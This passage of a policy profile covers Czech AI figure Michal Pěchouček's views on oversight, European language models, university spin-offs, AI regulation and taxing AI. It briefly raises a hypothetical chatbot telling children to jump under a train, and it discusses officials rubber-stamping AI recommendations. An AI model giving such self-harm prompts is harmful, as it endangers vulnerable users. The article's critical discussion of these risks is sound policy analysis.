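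The AI Act covers only part of this danger. It bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in harmful ways, but someone who gradually hands over decisions to a useful assistant is not being deceived. The Act's requirement of human oversight for high-risk systems is more relevant, but it depends on the person in charge still being able to recognise a bad recommendation and being prepared to overrule it. An official who approves whatever the software suggests meets the requirement only on paper. Pěchouček's worry could therefore support stricter oversight, or it could suggest that oversight will fail unless schools and employers make sure people keep using their own judgement. He has described a version of the problem at universities, where AI checks assignments that another AI has written. "It's a little dystopian, but that's how it is," he said in Český rozhlas' *Matematika je pod brutálním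 útokem AI* (2026).

His advice in Vogue that universities should use AI everywhere addressed a different question, about slow institutions rather than society. He said there that failing to adopt AI was a much greater danger than any negative consequences. But students can also lose the habit of deciding for themselves, and he wants universities to keep teaching fundamentals, such as what an algorithm is, even though programmers now write code with AI.

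On TV Noe, Pěchouček called AI ethics and safety "interconnected vessels" and said that research on them exists, but that its impact "does not match the rapid development" of AI. His remark is compatible with three responses. One is to be cautious and ask developers to wait until researchers can test their systems properly. Another is to delay detailed rules, since legislators can't require tests that nobody has yet designed. A third is to spend more on the research.

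## 2026: what he wants Europe and Czechia to do

On 23 April 2026, six universities and dozens of companies from energy, healthcare and security launched the National Artificial Intelligence Center. The center is meant to bring Czech AI research into everyday use in Czech firms. Pěchouček explained the idea the same day in a Czech Television interview, which CTU (2026) published in a rough English translation. He said universities had "unique expertise" in AI and a responsibility to help society benefit from it.

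He thinks competitive industry follows competitive science. He says every place that is highly competitive in AI grew up around cutting-edge science. Czechia has such science, so it could set trends instead of "just catching up" with them.

The first half of this is plausible, since Silicon Valley grew up next to Stanford and Berkeley. But good science is not enough, since Europe still trails in AI despite being, in Pěchouček's view, a scientific superpower. If he is right about the science, Europe's problem must be what happens to research afterwards, and most of his work as rector concerns that step.

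He also expects that AI systems useful to Czech companies will combine large and small language models, with specialised agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) working together. CTU has studied agents since 2000, so he believes it can help industry apply them in software and manufacturing. This approach would suit a small country, which could specialise in combining models without building the largest ones. Agents are also his own field. Much of the older research dealt with hand-programmed agents, and it is uncertain how much of it applies to agents built on language models.

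### European language models

The interviewer asked whether it still made sense to build a European language model when the same few companies kept leading the field. Pěchouček called it "a meaningful endeavor for many reasons," saying that Europe needs its own key technologies to be technologically resilient and that the work has scientific value. He was referring to OpenEuroLLM, a project of more than 20 European research institutions led by Jan Hajič of Charles University.

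A European model is unlikely to match the best American and Chinese ones, because no academic consortium can spend nearly as much on data centres as the leading American companies. But for resilience, it only needs to be good enough for a Czech ministry or hospital to keep working if a foreign company or government cuts off access to foreign models.

That requires somebody to keep the European model up to date and run it on computers that Europe controls. American companies hold most of the European cloud market. *prg.ai newsletter #61* quotes a line from a 2026 conference in Poznań: "Europe depends on infrastructure it doesn't own." Europeans can already get part of the protection Pěchouček wants by downloading Chinese open-weight models and running them on their own machines, where the developer can't switch them off. But they would still have no say over the training data and no guarantee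 that the next version will be free to download.

Pěchouček named the scientific reason but did not explain it before moving on to the Czech role in leading the project. One possible explanation is that researchers can study a model properly only if they know what went into it and can repeat parts of the training, which commercial developers rarely allow. People also learn how to train large models by working on them, and some may later work for European companies. The comparison with American models weakens the scientific reason less than the resilience one, because even a model well behind the leaders can be useful for research.

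He expresses more concern about dependence here than in 2025, when he treated CTU's reliance on Microsoft as a question of good purchasing. The two views are compatible if a university may buy from the best supplier as long as Europe keeps an alternative in reserve. He hasn't said at what point dependence becomes too risky.

### Founders as well as employees

In June CTU announced that it wanted to educate company founders as well as employees. Jakub Nešetřil, the vice-rector for entrepreneurship, is in charge. He sold his start-up, Apiary, to Oracle in 2017. According to his figures, reported by Brejlová in *ČVUT chce být českým Stanfordem*, CTU has produced nine spin-offs in its history, six of them in the preceding twelve months. The Technical University of Munich produces 100 to 150 start-ups a year and Stanford at least 350.

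The comparison probably makes CTU look worse than it is, because a spin-off is a company built on the university's own research, while the figures for Munich and Stanford seem to cover start-ups of every kind. Filip Zelenka of the weekly Respekt, whose commentary appears in English as CTU's *Michal Pěchouček brought courage to the technical university* (2026), concludes from the same numbers that CTU could produce at least dozens of companies a year, but the numbers alone don't support that. His better argument is that Czech industry accounts for more than 20 per cent of GDP and gives technical founders customers nearby.

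The model is UnternehmerTUM, the entrepreneurship centre affiliated with the Munich university. In a June interview for the Czech car industry association's website, which CTU (2026) republished in English, Pěchouček called Munich's incubator "my great role model" and said it generates 140 start-ups a year and looks after 650. UnternehmerTUM has 500 employees. To match that in proportion to its student numbers, CTU would need 160, which Nešetřil thinks is more than all Czech university transfer offices have together. He would start with about 50.

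Nešetřil is also building CTU's "Venture Builder", which looks for research teams without a product and helps them develop one. He expects results to take about seven years, which is longer than Pěchouček's current term, and the cost could reach hundreds of millions of crowns. He has asked investment funds to take part. When Mareš visited in November, a display in Pěchouček's meeting room showed that 277 days of the term had passed and 1,183 remained.

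Besides the difficulty with money, Czech universities give department heads a reason to discourage founders. A research team earns credit for its articles, which helps it win grants. When a researcher leaves to start a company, the team publishes less and then loses funding. Brejlová quotes Pěchouček as saying of deans and department heads, "They lost cheap labor." CTU's management therefore wants to judge them partly on the success of start-ups that come out of their faculties and departments.

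It also wants to take less from the companies. CTU currently asks for 10 per cent of sales and a 10 per cent stake that later investment does not dilute. When a company issues new shares to an investor, the existing owners' percentages normally shrink. Because the university's stays fixed, the founders and earlier investors give up more, which makes the company harder to finance. Nešetřil has promised to reduce these demands but hasn't named a figure.

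He wants founders to leave the university completely and "burn bridges". Pěchouček agrees that part-time academic work gets in the way, since successful founders had to risk everything on their company at some stage. Yet in 2025 he suggested guaranteeing academics their old posts if a company failed. A guarantee might persuade more academics to start companies, though founders with no post to return to might be more determined. CTU could offer full-time leave with a right to return, which would keep most of both advantages.

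The rector can't do much about what happens to these companies once they grow. Czechia has produced 89 start-ups per million inhabitants over the past decade, against a European average of 208 and nearly 700 in Estonia, according to figures from a seminar in the Chamber of Deputies that CTU (2026) republished. Forty-three per cent of Czech start-ups that reach a value of $50 million move abroad. One founder at the seminar said Americans account for 68 per cent of European start-up acquisitions. Marek Miltner, co-founder of the start-up PangeAI, called "overregulated Europe" a myth but advised Czech AI companies with global ambitions to incorporate in Delaware, saying American investors won't take the time to understand European company forms.

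This is in tension with his case for resilience. Pěchouček sold Cognitive Security to Cisco, and Nešetřil sold Apiary to Oracle. Both sales probably brought money and experience back to Prague, but they also moved European technology into American ownership. If CTU educates founders who do the same, Czechia will be richer, but Europe will not own more of its key technologies. To own more of them, Europe would need investors who can finance companies through their later stages, as well as European buyers.

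The photograph with Mareš's article shows Pěchouček with Helmut Schönenberger, the head of UnternehmerTUM, so the headline's "I believe in Europe" seems more likely to express confidence that a European university can produce successful companies than a judgment on EU policy.

### Business inside the university

By October he had assembled a 19-member industry council to help remove obstacles to cooperation between CTU and companies. *Průša, Kijonková, Vlček a další* (Hronová, 2026) lists the entrepreneurs Josef Průša and Simona Kijonková and the former Avast chief Ondřej Vlček among his recruits. Hronová contrasts the plan with some academics' worry that business could gain too much influence over universities. As background, she cites the dispute over the education minister's reform of university governance, in which universities have mainly asked for safeguards against political influence.

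He came closest to answering this in the June interview, before the council existed. He said companies want a solution within three to six months, while universities work on problems that will matter in five to ten years. He would "certainly not" adapt CTU to short-term tasks. He said companies should instead ask CTU where research on their technologies is heading, as Californian firms do with Berkeley. He gave Toyota's work with CTU on machine vision for cars as an example. He was equally critical of universities that only want companies' money to pay for their own plans.

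That would protect researchers from becoming a cheap repair service. It does less to address worries about which subjects CTU will choose to study or whether a sponsor can delay publication. In the same interview he said a university's success depends as much on its usefulness to society as on the quality of its publications, and that this usefulness is proportional to the money it draws from industry. By that measure, research that no company will pay for looks less useful, however much the public needs it, and this could easily include studies of the harm AI products do.

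Some of the new money comes without a commercial partner. Private donors gave €1 million for interdisciplinary projects by young researchers. Brejlová reports in *ČVUT má milion pro špičkové vědce ze zahraničí* a further pledge of $1 million to attract leading scientists from abroad, with help from the Bakala Foundation. Pěchouček has also opened talks on joining the EuroTech alliance, whose members include the technical universities of Munich, Lausanne and Eindhoven. He wants to reduce what he calls "academic inbreeding", Czech universities' habit of hiring people who have known only one university.

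### Regulation, taxes and phones

He also made his most direct call for AI regulation in the June interview. He told Libuše Bautzová that he disliked seeing resistance to regulation become a political issue. "Food, medicine, car manufacturing are regulated - so why not artificial intelligence?" he asked. People take medicines without knowing how they are made, he said, because medicines are regulated. He wanted to be sure that if he gave ChatGPT to his children, it would never tell them to jump under a train.

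Bautzová had asked what the regulation should look like, but Pěchouček mostly explained why it is needed. His comparisons with medicines, cars and food imply different kinds of regulation. Medicines and new types of car need an authority's approval before they can be sold, while most food is sold without individual approval, under general safety rules and inspections. Requiring prior approval for AI would be much stricter than the EU AI Act, which lets developers release general-purpose models without a licence. General rules and inspections would be closer to what the Act already does.

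He also said AI was "not regulated" and compared it to something that has broken off its chain. That isn't accurate for the EU, where duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, though the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. He may have meant the world as a whole. He named cybersecurity as the area of greatest risk.

His other major request is a debate on taxing AI. In the FLOW interview in May, summarised by CTU (2026), he said he expects AI to hit the middle class hardest. When middle-class jobs disappear, the state loses the taxes on those wages, with fatal effects on public budgets. If the state doesn't deal with this in time, he said, society risks a "breakdown of social harmony" that would sharply reduce property values. So even people who own enough to live without a wage have a reason to care.

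How urgent this is depends on how many jobs disappear and how quickly. In June he said half of American software engineering graduates were already unemployed. That is implausibly high for unemployment in the usual sense, and he or the translator may have meant graduates without a job in their field. He was more reassuring a few weeks later in an E15 interview, republished by Czech Technical University. He said people will keep some role in production and development because removing human supervision altogether, the last mile of automation, is extremely expensive. He also said workers would lose their jobs to a person who can use AI rather than to AI itself. If he is right, the tax base will shrink more slowly than his warning suggests.

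The economic case for an AI tax rests on how heavily states tax work. Suppose an employee costs a firm 100 crowns an hour, of which 40 go to the state, and software that does the same work costs 80, almost untaxed. The firm saves 20 crowns by switching and the state loses 40, at least until the employee finds another job. Taxes can therefore push firms to replace people even when the software is no better. Max Klimeš, co-founder of the start-up HTG Medical, complained at the seminar in the Chamber of Deputies that because of labour costs, he can hire only seven people in Czechia on a budget that would pay for ten elsewhere. A tax on AI would reduce the incentive to replace workers and recover some of the lost revenue.

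But the tax would also fall on AI that makes workers more productive without replacing anyone. Firms would use less of it and produce less, leaving less income to tax. Officials would have to decide which software counts as AI, and companies would relabel their products or buy AI services through a country without the tax. Czechia would be especially exposed if it acted alone, and the tax would work against the National AI Center, which exists to get more AI into Czech firms.

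The second argument seems stronger for a single small country. Governments could address much of his concern without having to define AI, by taxing work less and profits or consumption more, preferably in coordination with other EU states. This would not solve the problem of taxing the profits that American AI companies earn from European customers. Pěchouček could accept this solution, since he has asked for a debate and not for a particular tax.

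He complains that politicians neglect the subject. Prg.ai later reported that by June the labour minister had announced a group to monitor AI's effect on employment and prepare scenarios.

His request to limit phones in schools is much more concrete, and he signed the spring petition in support of it. He told E15 that phones "reduce the teacher's performance" and take away time that children could spend creatively without interruption.

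### His access to politicians

In the spring or early summer of 2026, Pěchouček attended a meeting in Prague with Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for digital policy, including the AI Act. Jan Kavalírek, the Czech government's former AI commissioner, hosted it. According to the prg.ai newsletter, the meeting dealt mainly with the successes of Czech AI, and the message was that "Brussels must count on us". The newsletter reports no remarks by Pěchouček, so the meeting shows that he had access to the Commission but not what he wanted from it.

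His seat on the Government Council for AI gives him a more regular channel. Prime Minister Andrej Babiš chairs the council, with industry minister Karel Havlíček as first deputy chair and Lukáš Kačena, the government's AI commissioner and a former director of prg.ai, as executive deputy chair. Hospodářské noviny's *Je to velké téma, říká o AI Babiš a založí Radu vlády* (2026) credits the initiative to Vladimír Mařík of CIIRC. Besides Mařík and Pěchouček, the members include Hajič, Vlček, Harvard vice-president Klára Jelínková and Resistant AI founder Martin Rehák.

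Pěchouček knows many of these people well. Vlček ran Avast while Pěchouček was its technology chief and now advises him at CTU, and Pěchouček has invested in Rehák's company. They are experts, but they are likely to agree on many things, and several would gain from public spending on Czech AI.

The Council will coordinate the national AI strategy and prepare proposals for the government's most important decisions. It will focus on the use of AI in public administration and in companies, especially smaller firms and start-ups. Members are unpaid, and the industry ministry runs the Council within its existing budget. Kačena told Brejlová that members can take suggestions to him, to selected ministers or to the prime minister "without intermediaries". He got the idea for the Council from a meeting with Singapore's ambassador, who praised his own country's council.

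This remit fits Pěchouček's plans for start-ups and industry better than his calls for regulation and a debate on tax. But Babiš mentioned both AI safety and competitiveness when he announced the Council, so a member could reasonably raise both. The government already has about twenty councils, and Lukáš Benzl, director of the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence, wants this one to produce concrete measures for Czech firms rather than more strategies and discussion, and to treat AI as more than a question of regulation.

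Pěchouček has made no known public statement about the Council's work. On Czech Radio (Český rozhlas) on 22 November, he said universities should understand the future and shape it. On 1 December a separate AI committee discussed the new Council and AI's effects on the labour market and education, Průmysl a obchod ČR reported. The agenda also included the Cloud and AI Development Act, another piece of European legislation.
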